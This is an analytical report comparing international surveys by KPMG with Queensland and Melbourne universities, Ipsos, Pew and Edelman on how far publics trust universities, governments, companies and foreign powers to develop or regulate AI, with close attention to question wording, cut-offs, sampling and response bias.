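# Which institutions publics trust to develop and regulate AI: evidence from cross-national surveys

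## How surveys measure trust in institutions that develop or regulate AI

Since 2022 several organisations have run large surveys of public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) in many countries. Part of each survey covers whether people trust universities, governments, armed forces, technology companies or foreign powers to develop, use or regulate AI. A university team in Australia, first at Queensland and then at Melbourne, produces one series with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The polling company Ipsos publishes an annual AI Monitor. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in the United States, asked people in 25 countries about AI regulation. The public relations firm Edelman measures trust in institutions every year in its Trust Barometer.

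Surveys disagree on whether people trust companies or government more. In Edelman (2026), business leads government by 64% to 53% on a question that does not mention AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) asked about AI specifically and found that, in advanced economies, 60% of people had at least moderate confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use it, and 58% had at least moderate confidence in their government. Counting only high or very high confidence in the same answers puts government ahead, by 26% to 23%. Much of the disagreement comes from how the surveys are designed.

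### Two tasks

Surveys can measure trust in AI systems or trust in the institutions that develop or regulate them. Gillespie and Lockey's team measured trust in AI systems with questions such as how willing people were to rely on what a system tells them or to share information about themselves with it. People with more confidence in institutions tend to trust AI systems more (the correlation is 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match), but someone can use a chatbot every day and still doubt the company behind it. This report covers only trust in institutions to develop and regulate AI.

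Developing and using AI means building a system or running one, for example in a hospital or a tax office, while regulating and governing AI means setting and enforcing the rules. The difference matters most for companies, because a person may well think a technology firm is competent to build AI but is the wrong body to regulate it.

Trusting a regulator is also different from thinking it should regulate, because people can want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it does so well. In the Melbourne study, 69% agreed that government or existing regulators should regulate AI, and 65% agreed that the industry should, but only 43% thought the current rules were adequate.

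When people say whether they trust an institution to develop or regulate AI, their answers partly reflect their general trust in that institution. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports the Pew survey, found that people with a favourable view of the European Union, the United States or China were generally more likely to trust that power to regulate AI. The clearest case is India, where 89% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Fewer than half of adults there had heard even a little about the technology, so many of those answers are unlikely to be judgements about AI policy.

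### The surveys side by side

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the dates and sample of the latest AI Monitor it covers. The 2022 row below comes from the Queensland team's earlier study, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| Survey and sponsor | Fieldwork | Countries; people | Interviews | Question | Institutions | Scale and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland, KPMG | Late 2022 | 17; over 17,000 | Online | Confidence to develop and use AI, and separately to regulate and govern it, in the public's best interests | Universities, armed forces, government, technology companies and others | Five points; "moderate" and above |
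| Gillespie and colleagues: University of Melbourne, KPMG | Nov 2024 to mid-Jan 2025 | 47; 48,340 | Online | Confidence "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" | Universities and research institutions, healthcare institutions, big technology companies, commercial organisations, government | Five points; "moderate" and above |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 21 Mar to 4 Apr 2025 | 30; 23,216 | Mostly online | Agreement that one trusts one's government to regulate AI responsibly | Own government; a separate item on companies and personal data | Degrees of agreement; any agreement |
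| Poushter and colleagues: Pew Research Center | 8 Jan to 26 Apr 2025 | 25; about 31,900 | Telephone, face to face, and recruited panels | Trust "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively" | Own country, EU, US, China | Four points; "a lot" or "some" |
| Edelman Trust Barometer | 23 Oct to 18 Nov 2025 | 28; nearly 34,000 | Online | General trust in each institution to do what is right | Business, government, media, non-governmental organisations | Nine points; 6 and above |

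Pew did not ask about companies, so its figures cannot show whether people trust companies more than they trust governments. The 2025 Melbourne confidence question covers only the development and use of AI, whereas Pew asked about regulation. The two surveys' figures for government therefore cover different tasks as well as different samples.

### Cut-offs, averages and medians

Every headline percentage depends on a cut-off, the point on the answer scale from which researchers count a respondent as trusting. The Melbourne scale has five answers (very low, low, moderate, high and very high), and the headline figures include the middle one. Edelman's scale has its midpoint at 5, and the count begins at 6. Someone who chooses the middle answer therefore counts as confident in Melbourne's figures but as not trusting in Edelman's. Pew offers no middle answer, so the same person has to choose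 between "some" trust and "not too much".

Excluding "moderate" answers from the Melbourne count lowers confidence in government in advanced economies from 58% to 26%. In emerging economies, commercial organisations lead government by 75% to 65% when "moderate" counts as confidence, but the two are level at 39% when it doesn't. Big technology companies score higher than government in both groups of countries, whether or not "moderate" is counted. That ranking is more robust than the one for commercial organisations, which depends on how the analyst treats "moderate" answers.

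How surveys treat respondents with no opinion makes a smaller difference. Pew reports them separately (a median of 12% were not sure whether they trusted their own country). Where fewer than 5% chose "don't know", the Melbourne team left those answers out and recalculated the percentages.

Summary figures across countries depend on how each country is weighted. The Melbourne team interviewed roughly a thousand people in each country, and an average across countries gives Latvia the same weight as India. Pew reports the median of its 25 national percentages. Neither figure represents the world's population. For example, Pew's results were 89% in India and 22% in Greece. The average of the two is about 56% if the countries count equally, but above 88% if they are weighted by population, because India has about 140 times as many people as Greece.

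The choice of countries also affects the results. The International Monetary Fund classes 30 of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey as advanced economies and 17 as emerging, so an average across all of them gives more weight to advanced economies. Stanford HAI notes that the countries in the AI Monitor have changed over the years, so changes in its average may partly reflect which countries were added or dropped. The Melbourne team used a safer method, comparing results over time only for the 17 countries it had surveyed in 2022.

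### Online samples and the connected population

Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and in person in another 10, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In Australia and the United States, it used panels whose members were recruited by probability sampling. The American panel was recruited from home addresses drawn at random, so nearly every adult had a chance of selection. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that ran a probability-based survey of 2,021 Americans, says probability sampling reduces self-selection bias, the distortion that arises when people decide for themselves whether to be in a sample.

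Most online surveys recruit people who chose to take part. For a multi-country survey with Google, Ipsos (2026) drew its samples outside the United States from online panels and from "river" sampling, which recruits respondents as they browse the web. These samples are not based on a population frame (a list that covers the whole population) in the traditional sense. Ipsos fills fixed targets and then weights the answers to match each country's population. Even when weighting corrects the share of older people in a sample, the results still leave out the opinions of older people who are never online.

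The samples in Ipsos's regular multi-country polls represent some countries' populations better than others. In its notes, Ipsos treats its samples in countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan as representative of adults under 75. It describes those in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye, among others, as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and advises readers to take the results as the views of a "connected" segment. India's sample covers part of the urban population.

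Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, and describe them as nationally representative with some exceptions. In many emerging economies, the samples do not match the population on education. University graduates make up 87% of the Indian sample, 82% of the Egyptian and 78% of the Nigerian. Women make up 32% of the sample in the United Arab Emirates. The differences between emerging and advanced economies remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. This is a useful check on those differences, but it does not correct the percentages themselves or account for income or city living.

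Edelman found that people on high incomes trusted institutions more than people on low incomes did, by 15 points across its 28 countries and by 26 points in Indonesia and Nigeria. A sample with too few poor people in such countries will probably overstate trust. Still, online sampling cannot be the whole reason emerging economies look more trusting, because Pew's face-to-face interviews also found high trust in one's own country to regulate AI, at 74% in Indonesia and 89% in India. In-person interviews can also distort results, since some people will give the interviewer the answer that seems polite.

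### What respondents take "AI" to mean

The term "AI" may not be understood the same way across countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes 48 test interviews that the polling company Gallup held in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. When asked what AI meant to them, people mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools or the predictive systems that businesses use. An abstract definition confused people more than it helped them, so Gallup defined AI by its common uses and named tools familiar in each country.

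The Melbourne team gave respondents a fairly abstract definition adapted from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's, followed by everyday examples such as detecting credit card fraud. If many people still had a chatbot in mind, the question about developing and using AI suits technology companies, which make chatbots, better than it suits governments. Gallup's interviews suggest this could happen, but there were too few to show how much it changes any percentage.

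### Habits of answering

People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Some favour the ends of a scale and others the middle. In *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (2006), Anne-Wil Harzing compared students in 26 countries and found major national differences in these habits, which correlated with cultural traits such as collectivism. Students gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers to those in their own language. Because students do not represent a country's whole population, the study is better evidence that these habits differ between countries than of how strong they are in the general population.

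Acquiescence most directly affects the AI Monitor, which asks respondents whether they agree with a statement of trust, and it raises the figures for countries where people tend to agree with survey statements. Favoring the ends of the scale distorts the published percentages less, since "high" and "very high" fall on the same side of the cut-off. The percentages are more distorted when respondents favor the middle, at least in the KPMG studies, because "moderate" answers count as confidence. This is another reason to look at the stricter count when comparing countries in those studies.

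Habits such as a general tendency to agree cannot easily change how institutions rank within one country, because a person who rates one institution generously does the same for the others. They also don't explain why the gap between emerging and advanced economies in the Melbourne study is 20 points for big technology companies and only 7 for government, since a general tendency to agree would have raised both by similar amounts. The team also removed respondents who rushed or failed attention checks, and treated a run of identical answers as a warning sign. These checks can catch careless answers but don't detect a sincere preference for agreeing.

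### Reluctance to criticise the government

In an authoritarian state, a respondent may fear that a critical answer will reach the authorities. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested for this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), using list experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party. A list experiment randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. For example, averages of 2.0 and 2.6 would imply about 60%.

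When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Party. The list experiments yielded estimates between 50% and 70%, which the researchers still consider an upper bound because some people may hide their views in list experiments too. These estimates have wide margins of error, but a gap of 20 to 40 points is hard to attribute to random error.

Fear of answering candidly is most likely to inflate the AI figures for confidence in one's own government in countries such as China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. If respondents in those four countries overstated their confidence by a hypothetical 30 points, the Melbourne average for its 17 emerging economies would be about 7 points too high. That would account for the entire gap between emerging (65%) and advanced economies (58%) in confidence in government. China alone would contribute less than 2 of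 those points. In the 2022 study, which grouped China with Brazil, India and South Africa, the same overstatement in China alone would raise the average by 7 or 8 points. The true effect may well be smaller, because a question about AI is less dangerous to answer than one about the Communist Party.

Correcting for guarded answers about government would put companies further ahead of government in emerging economies, unless people in China also guard their answers about large technology firms because they see them as close to the state. Edelman's general trust scores have the same problem, with China and the United Arab Emirates at the top of the index with 80 each. Pew's figures for trust in China do not, because Pew only interviewed people in other countries.

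## The Queensland and Melbourne studies with KPMG: universities, armed forces, governments and technology companies

The two KPMG studies are the main source on how much people trust universities and armed forces with AI. Respondents rated these institutions on the same scale as governments and companies. The questions in both studies covered developing and using AI, but the countries surveyed and the lists of institutions differ.

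### Six institutions before ChatGPT

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) reports on the late 2022 survey of 17 countries, only four of which were emerging economies. The team collected the answers just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

National universities did best, with 82% of respondents having at least moderate confidence in them to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Defence forces followed at 77%, then technology companies at 71%, and government and commercial organisations at 63% each. In countries such as Australia, Canada and France, respondents had about as much confidence in the sixth type of institution, international research organisations, as in universities.

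The team also asked about regulating and governing AI. In their country profiles, Gillespie and colleagues give one range of figures for both tasks, and universities, international research organisations and defence forces lead again. Between 79% and 81% of Australians had confidence in these three, as did 80% to 86% of people in France. Many respondents were probably rating how much they respect each institution rather than how well it would do the task, since neither universities nor armies normally write or enforce rules for technology.

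Defence forces were among the top three in Finland (87% to 90%) and Estonia (86% to 93%). Both countries border Russia, and its invasion of Ukraine earlier that year may have raised people's regard for their own armed forces. The question also did not specify how the military would use AI. Someone might be happy for an army to use it to schedule repairs but object to its use in choosing targets. Ipsos asks separately about AI in national defence.

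Confidence in government varied widely by country. In China, 86% of respondents had high or very high confidence in their government and 99% had at least moderate confidence, though fear of criticising the government may have inflated both figures. In South Africa and the United States, about half of respondents lacked confidence in their government.

Technology companies were 8 points ahead of government in the 17-country average, but they did not lead in every country. In Finland, 73% had confidence in government, compared with 60% to 64% for technology companies and commercial organisations. Estonians had about equal confidence in government (71%) and technology companies (70%). In Canada, 36% lacked confidence in government and 39% in technology companies. These national figures cover governing AI as well as developing it, which may improve government's results.

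### Five institutions in 2025

For the 2025 study, Gillespie and colleagues left armed forces and international research organisations out of the list of institutions and included healthcare institutions. The list also had "big technology companies", with Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent given as examples, and commercial organisations, such as retailers and banks. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each answer.

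| Institution | Economies | Low or very low | Moderate | High or very high | Moderate and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | Advanced | 15 | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| | Emerging | 12 | 30 | 58 | 88 |
| Healthcare institutions | Advanced | 22 | 37 | 41 | 78 |
| | Emerging | 20 | 33 | 47 | 80 |
| Big technology companies | Advanced | 36 | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| | Emerging | 16 | 29 | 55 | 84 |
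| Commercial organisations | Advanced | 40 | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| | Emerging | 25 | 36 | 39 | 75 |
| Government | Advanced | 42 | 32 | 26 | 58 |
| | Emerging | 35 | 26 | 39 | 65 |

Universities are the most trusted institutions in both groups of countries. They lead big technology companies by 21 points in advanced economies but by only 4 in emerging economies, where technology companies also score slightly higher than healthcare institutions.

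The contrast is sharper between individual countries. Over 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. The share was lowest in eight advanced economies, including the United States and the United Kingdom, where it ranged from 60% in France to 46% in New Zealand. National loyalty may explain part of the gap, since people in China may have been thinking of domestic firms such as Huawei and Tencent, while people in France were probably thinking of foreign ones. It can't explain all of it, because none of the companies the team names is Nigerian or Egyptian.

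### Without the "moderate" answers

In advanced economies, 64% of people have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, but 30% have more than moderate confidence. Excluding moderate confidence lowers the figure for government by a similar amount and the figure for universities by 35 points, to 50%.

Universities, healthcare institutions and big technology companies hold the same places in the ranking in both groups of countries. Only the order of government and commercial organisations differs.

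Government narrows the gap with commercial organisations because opinion about it is more divided. In both groups of countries, it has the largest share of people with low confidence but fewer "moderate" answers than commercial organisations. Subtracting the share with low confidence from the share with high confidence gives −16 for government and −17 for commercial organisations in advanced economies, which is effectively a tie. In emerging economies, commercial organisations are clearly ahead, at +14 against +4.

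The same subtraction gives −6 for big technology companies in advanced economies and +39 in emerging ones. More people in advanced economies therefore have low confidence in these companies than high confidence, which is not apparent from the headline figure of 64%.

The stricter count also widens the gap between emerging and advanced economies, from 7 points to 13 for government and from 20 to 25 for big technology companies.

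### Differences among emerging economies

Confidence in government varied widely among the emerging economies, which averaged 65%. Argentina is one of 13 countries where at least half of respondents lacked confidence in their government to develop and use AI. China is one of six where between 65% and 90% had confidence in theirs. Gillespie and colleagues give only these ranges in their text, but the ranges imply that confidence was at least 15 points higher in China than in Argentina.

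Both groups include emerging and advanced economies. The 13 countries consist of four emerging economies (Argentina, Colombia, Hungary and Romania) and nine advanced ones, including Italy, Japan and the United States. The six consist of four emerging economies (China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and two advanced ones (Norway and Singapore). Whether a country's economy is emerging is therefore a weak predictor of how people there rate their government, but a better one of how they rate big technology companies.

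Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) suggests that people in emerging economies are more positive about AI because it offers them relatively greater benefits and opportunities. This could explain their confidence in the companies that supply it, but it explains confidence in government less well. In Argentina, Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of people expected benefits from AI and 79% accepted or approved of it, yet at least half lacked confidence in their government's use of it.

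### Comparing 2022 with 2025

The two studies don't provide a trend for confidence in institutions. In an appendix, Gillespie and colleagues list changes since 2022 in the 17 countries they surveyed twice. The list includes worry about AI, willingness to rely on it and the perceived adequacy of safeguards, but not confidence in universities, governments or companies.

The headline figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Average confidence in big technology companies across all 47 countries is about 71%, the same as for technology companies in 2022. But emerging economies, where confidence in these companies is high, were 4 of the 17 countries in the first study and 17 of the 47 in the second. People may also feel differently about "big technology companies" than about technology companies in general. These differences could easily hide a real fall in confidence in the original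 17 countries.

The 2025 study has no figures on armed forces or on confidence in any institution to regulate AI, so the evidence on both is four years old and predates the spread of chatbots. Its closest measure is whether people think current rules and safeguards are adequate, which 55% did in emerging economies and 37% in advanced ones. The team attributes the higher figure mainly to India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. This measure is a poor substitute for confidence in a regulator, since someone who trusts the government to write good rules may still be dissatisfied because it hasn't written any yet.

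### General trust in government

People who trust their government in general tend to have confidence in it on AI too. In the 2022 data, the correlations between general trust in government and confidence in it on AI were 0.80 and 0.82. Squaring these figures shows that one measure statistically accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in the other. In the 2025 study, the correlation between confidence in institutions and trust in AI systems was 0.54, which corresponds to less than a third. The measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that answers about government and AI depend more on what people think of the government than on what they think of AI.

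If so, confidence could change after an election without anyone changing their mind about AI. In Brazil, 70% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in their government in 2022, but Gillespie and colleagues collected those answers before that year's election and the change of government that followed. The fieldwork for the 2025 study, from November 2024 to January 2025, overlapped with the handover between two American presidents, so some American respondents may have had the outgoing administration in mind and others the incoming one.

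### Whether confidence in institutions drives trust in AI

The Melbourne team makes a stronger claim, that institutional factors are the most important "driver" of trust in AI systems. The team bases this on structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates several relationships at once. The further a coefficient is from zero, the stronger the predictor's link with trust. The coefficient is 0.62 for the institutional factor, 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. Together, these four predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust between people.

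The institutional factor combines confidence in institutions to develop and use AI with the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. The belief about safeguards correlates more strongly with trust in AI (0.67, against 0.54 for confidence in institutions). One of the questions used to measure this belief was whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI. Feeling comfortable with AI is very close to trusting it, so part of the correlation probably comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. The coefficient of 0.62 therefore can't be read as the effect of confidence in universities, governments or companies.

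A more basic problem is that all the answers come from one questionnaire, which each person filled in once. Confidence in institutions may make people trust AI, but people who like AI may also think better of whoever builds it. Another factor, such as income, could raise both. People on high incomes are about twice as likely to trust AI as those on low incomes, and 69% of them consider current regulation sufficient, compared with 28% of people on low incomes. A habit of agreeing with survey statements would also raise both measures. In their notes on method, Gillespie and colleagues write that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from these data, which is hard to reconcile with calling the predictors drivers.

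They also point out that a similar model fitted their earlier survey. This makes the association less likely to be a fluke, but a second survey of the same design can't show the direction of influence.

The changes since 2022 partly test whether views of safeguards affect trust in AI. Across the 17 countries, the average rating of safeguards stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. Willingness fell most in Japan, from 4.0 to 3.3, although the rating of safeguards rose slightly there. In South Korea, the rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but willingness to rely on AI did not change. Both measures fell in Germany, which fits the claim better. These results suggest that something other than views of safeguards caused most of the decline, but they don't rule out an effect of institutions on trust, since other influences changed over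 the same period. To isolate the effect, researchers could tell randomly assigned groups that a university, a company or a government had built the same AI system, and compare how much each group trusted it.

### Whom people want to regulate AI

In the 2025 study, international law and regulation was the most popular option for regulating AI, with the support of 76% of respondents overall and at least 60% in every country. The team did not measure how trustworthy respondents considered international regulators. Co-regulation by industry, government and existing regulators followed at 71%, then government or existing regulators (69%), industry (65%) and a dedicated, independent AI regulator (64%).

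Respondents rated each option separately and could agree with all five, so the figures do not show which one they would choose. Although the independent regulator ranked low, only 15% opposed it, fewer than the 18% who opposed regulation by industry. Another 21% were neutral, perhaps because people find it hard to picture a body that doesn't exist in their country.

People's preferences for who should regulate AI only loosely match whom they trust. Although 69% wanted government or existing regulators to regulate AI, 40% had low confidence in their government to develop and use it. These figures total 109%, so at least 9% of respondents held both views, and the real share is probably much higher. Some of them may think only the state can make companies obey rules.

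Trust in industry and support for regulation by industry do seem to go together, at least in the 2022 country profiles. In France, 39% had little or no confidence in commercial organisations, and support for regulation by industry (54%) was 10 points lower than for a dedicated regulator. In Brazil, where attitudes to AI were among the most positive, more people supported regulation by industry (78%) than by a dedicated regulator (66%). In China, 86% had confidence in commercial organisations and 78% supported regulation by industry. KPMG (2025) reports that people in China now expect a combination of co-regulation with industry, government oversight and an independent regulator.

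Most of these preferences are about regulation in principle, because 83% of respondents across the 47 countries were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was highest in China, at 49%, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%.

### KPMG's funding and commercial interest

The Queensland team had grants from KPMG and the Australian government for the first study. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the second. In the university's record of the second study, Gillespie and colleagues state that the research team conducted and reported it independently. An advisory group gave feedback during the research, and the 2023 report had listed four of its members as KPMG advisers.

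KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells auditing and consulting services to companies that adopt AI. On its web page *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), it tells businesses that they need to maintain public trust to get a return on their investment in AI. KPMG also says there that KPMG Australia led the study in collaboration with the university, whereas the researchers say in their own report that the Queensland team led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. For the 2025 study, KPMG credits Gillespie and colleagues on its website with leading all four.

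KPMG gains no obvious advantage from the ranking of institutions. It has more to gain from the claim that safeguards and good governance drive trust, because it can sell help with both, and that claim also has the weakest support in the data. The team did report results that were less convenient for the firm. When it asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system, assurance by an independent third party, which an auditor could sell, came last of the eight measures at 74%, while the right to keep one's data out of the system came first at 86%.

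## Ipsos and Pew: trust in governments to regulate AI

In early 2025, Ipsos and Pew both asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI, which the 2025 Melbourne study did not ask. Their summary figures are nearly the same (an average of 54% for Ipsos and a median of 55% for Pew), but their results for individual countries often differ, by 20 percentage points or more in six of the 21 countries that both surveyed.

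### Ipsos on governments and companies

Ipsos (2025) asked people in 30 countries whether they agreed that they trusted their government "to regulate AI responsibly". On average 54% agreed, 37% disagreed and 9% did neither. Agreement was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), the only Southeast Asian countries in the survey. Stanford HAI also describes Southeast Asia as the region that most trusts its own governments on AI. Agreement was lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%).

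Ipsos suggests that low trust in government could partly explain why 64% of Americans said that AI products made them nervous. Other countries don't fit this explanation well. The Japanese trust their government about as little as Americans do but are the least nervous, at 29%. Singaporeans trust theirs the most, yet 58% are nervous. Trust in regulation is more closely associated with excitement about AI, which was highest in Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia.

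In the same survey, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, ranging from 72% in Indonesia to 29% in Sweden. For the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April, and an average of 47% trusted companies to do this. Trust was highest in India at 74%, up from 66% a year earlier, and lowest in France at 26%, down from 31%. The published country tables for 2026 do not include the question about government, so the 2025 figures for that question are the latest.

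Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) compares the 54% who trust their government to regulate AI with the 48% who trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and concludes that people are more likely to trust governments than business on AI. The two questions can't support that conclusion because they cover different tasks. Companies have often failed to keep personal data safe, so someone could trust a company to build good AI and still expect it to leak their data. The company question also covers any firm that uses AI, including shops and banks, while the government question covers only the respondent's own government.

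Even if the comparison were fair, the result would still vary by country. More people trusted the government to regulate AI than trusted companies with their data in 23 of the 30 countries, and the shares were equal in Thailand and Peru. The government's share was lower in the United States, India, Italy, South Africa and, by the widest margin, Hungary, where it was 33% against 55% for companies.

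Pew asked a better-matched pair of questions, though only in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The tasks still differ, but each is the institution's main task in AI, and Pew used the same scale for both.

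In the 2026 AI Monitor, 46% of people were comfortable with AI helping with national defence and 44% were not. This is the most recent figure in these surveys that bears on armed forces, but it does not measure trust in them. In the Queensland study, 77% had confidence in defence forces, so many people who trust armed forces are probably uneasy about this use of AI. Others may distrust armed forces but accept military AI because rival countries have it.

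### Pew on four regulators

Poushter and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted each of four powers to regulate AI: their own country, the European Union, the United States and China. Interviewers had already described AI as designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. The table gives the percentage with "a lot" of trust or "some" trust in each regulator, as a 25-country median and for nine of the countries.

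| | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Türkiye | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | – | 13 |

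Most of this trust is lukewarm. A median of only 17% have "a lot" of trust in their own country. India is an outlier at 71%. The next highest share is 39%, in Israel, and the share in the United States is 8%.

People trust the EU to regulate AI nearly as much as they trust their own countries. The median share who trust the EU was 54% in the nine member states surveyed and 48% elsewhere. Within the EU, the share ranges from about seven in ten in Germany and the Netherlands to about four in ten in Greece and Italy. Trust is lower in Latin America, at 35% in Mexico, 31% in Argentina and 26% in Brazil, though a third of Argentines were not sure.

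A median of 60% had little or no trust in China to regulate AI, and only 7% of Japanese adults trusted it. The exceptions were Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where majorities trusted China. Indonesians and South Africans trusted it more than they trusted the United States. In Nigeria, 79% trusted China and 79% trusted the United States, 33 points more than trusted Nigeria itself. Kenyans and Greeks also trusted all three outside powers more than their own country. Greeks had unusually little trust in Greece, while Kenyans trusted Kenya about as much as people elsewhere trusted their own countries but had unusually high trust in the outside powers.

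As in India, many of these answers can't be judgements about AI policy. In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI, but only 20% gave no opinion on the United States as a regulator. So at least 29% rated American regulation of a technology they had not heard of before the interview.

### Party and opinion of the power concerned

People who view a power favourably can be much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Türkiye, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the Turkish figures were 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people who viewed the EU favourably trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those who didn't. People's general opinion of a power almost certainly shapes their trust in it on AI, rather than the reverse, since few people would base their view of the United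 States on its AI rules.

Party politics has a similar effect. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of people with an unfavourable view. Pew found similar but smaller gaps for eight other European parties, including France's National Rally and Spain's Vox.

Supporters of such parties generally trusted the United States more, as did people on the right in most of the countries where Pew found a left-right difference. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left. Pew did most of its interviews in the first months of Donald Trump's second term, and some of these gaps might well have been smaller or reversed under a Democratic president.

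Americans' trust in their own country to regulate AI also differs by party. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. Confidence in "the U.S. government" shifted in both parties when the presidency changed hands. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew Research Center surveys found that the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the national figure rose only from 62% to 67%.

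Confidence in companies became partisan over the same period. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. The national figure was 59% in both years.

In 19 of the 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group trusted their country, compared with 16% of the concerned group.

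### Why Americans look more trusting in Pew

In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI, while 44% told Pew that they trusted the United States to do so. Timing can't explain the difference, because Pew asked Americans this question from 24 to 30 March, during Ipsos's fieldwork.

Undecided respondents don't explain the gap either. Without those who gave no opinion, the figures become 35% for Ipsos and 48% for Pew, and the gap is as wide as before.

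Question wording is the most likely explanation. Ipsos asked about "the government", which many people will take to mean the current administration. Pew asked about the country, which also includes Congress, the courts and the states, and may evoke some patriotism, especially in a list that includes China. Pew has asked Americans about both, which allows a partial test. In March 2025, 47% had little or no trust in "the United States" to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked about "the U.S. government", 62% had little or no confidence in 2024 and 67% in 2026. Distrust was 15 to 20 points higher when the question was about the government. In Ipsos's survey, which also asked about the government, 58% disagreed that they trusted it.

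The test is imperfect because Pew asked about "trust" in one case and "confidence" in the other, and the surveys were months apart. Distrust of the government could have dipped early in the new president's term and then recovered, but it would have had to fall by about 15 points and rise by about 20 in under two years. I think the difference in wording between "government" and "country" explains most of the gap.

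The effect of the other difference in wording, "responsibly" versus "effectively", remains untested. A person might expect the government to enforce its rules effectively but think the rules serve the wrong people. A pollster could measure the effect by randomly assigning half of one sample to each wording.

The samples also differ, though less than one might expect. Pew recruits its American panel at random, but 3,460 of the 3,605 people who took the March survey did so online, as Ipsos's respondents did. Pew's margin of error was 1.9 points, far too small to account for a gap of 13. Random recruitment also has limits, since the response rate was 3% after counting refusals and dropouts at every stage. Both samples would have to be asked the same question to show how much recruitment matters. But Pew's 2025 and 2026 respondents came from the same panel, so a change of wording seems able to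 produce a gap this large even when recruitment stays the same.

### South Africa

In Pew's survey, 64% of South Africans trusted their country to regulate AI and 24% did not. In Ipsos's survey, 55% trusted their government and 38% did not. In the Queensland study of late 2022, about half lacked confidence in their government on AI.

Pew and Ipsos results differ in the same direction in South Africa as in the United States, and the wording difference between "country" and "government" may explain the gap here too, though no one has tested this in South Africa. The cut-off for counting an answer as confidence can't explain the low Queensland figure, because that study included "moderate" answers, which should have made South Africans look more trusting.

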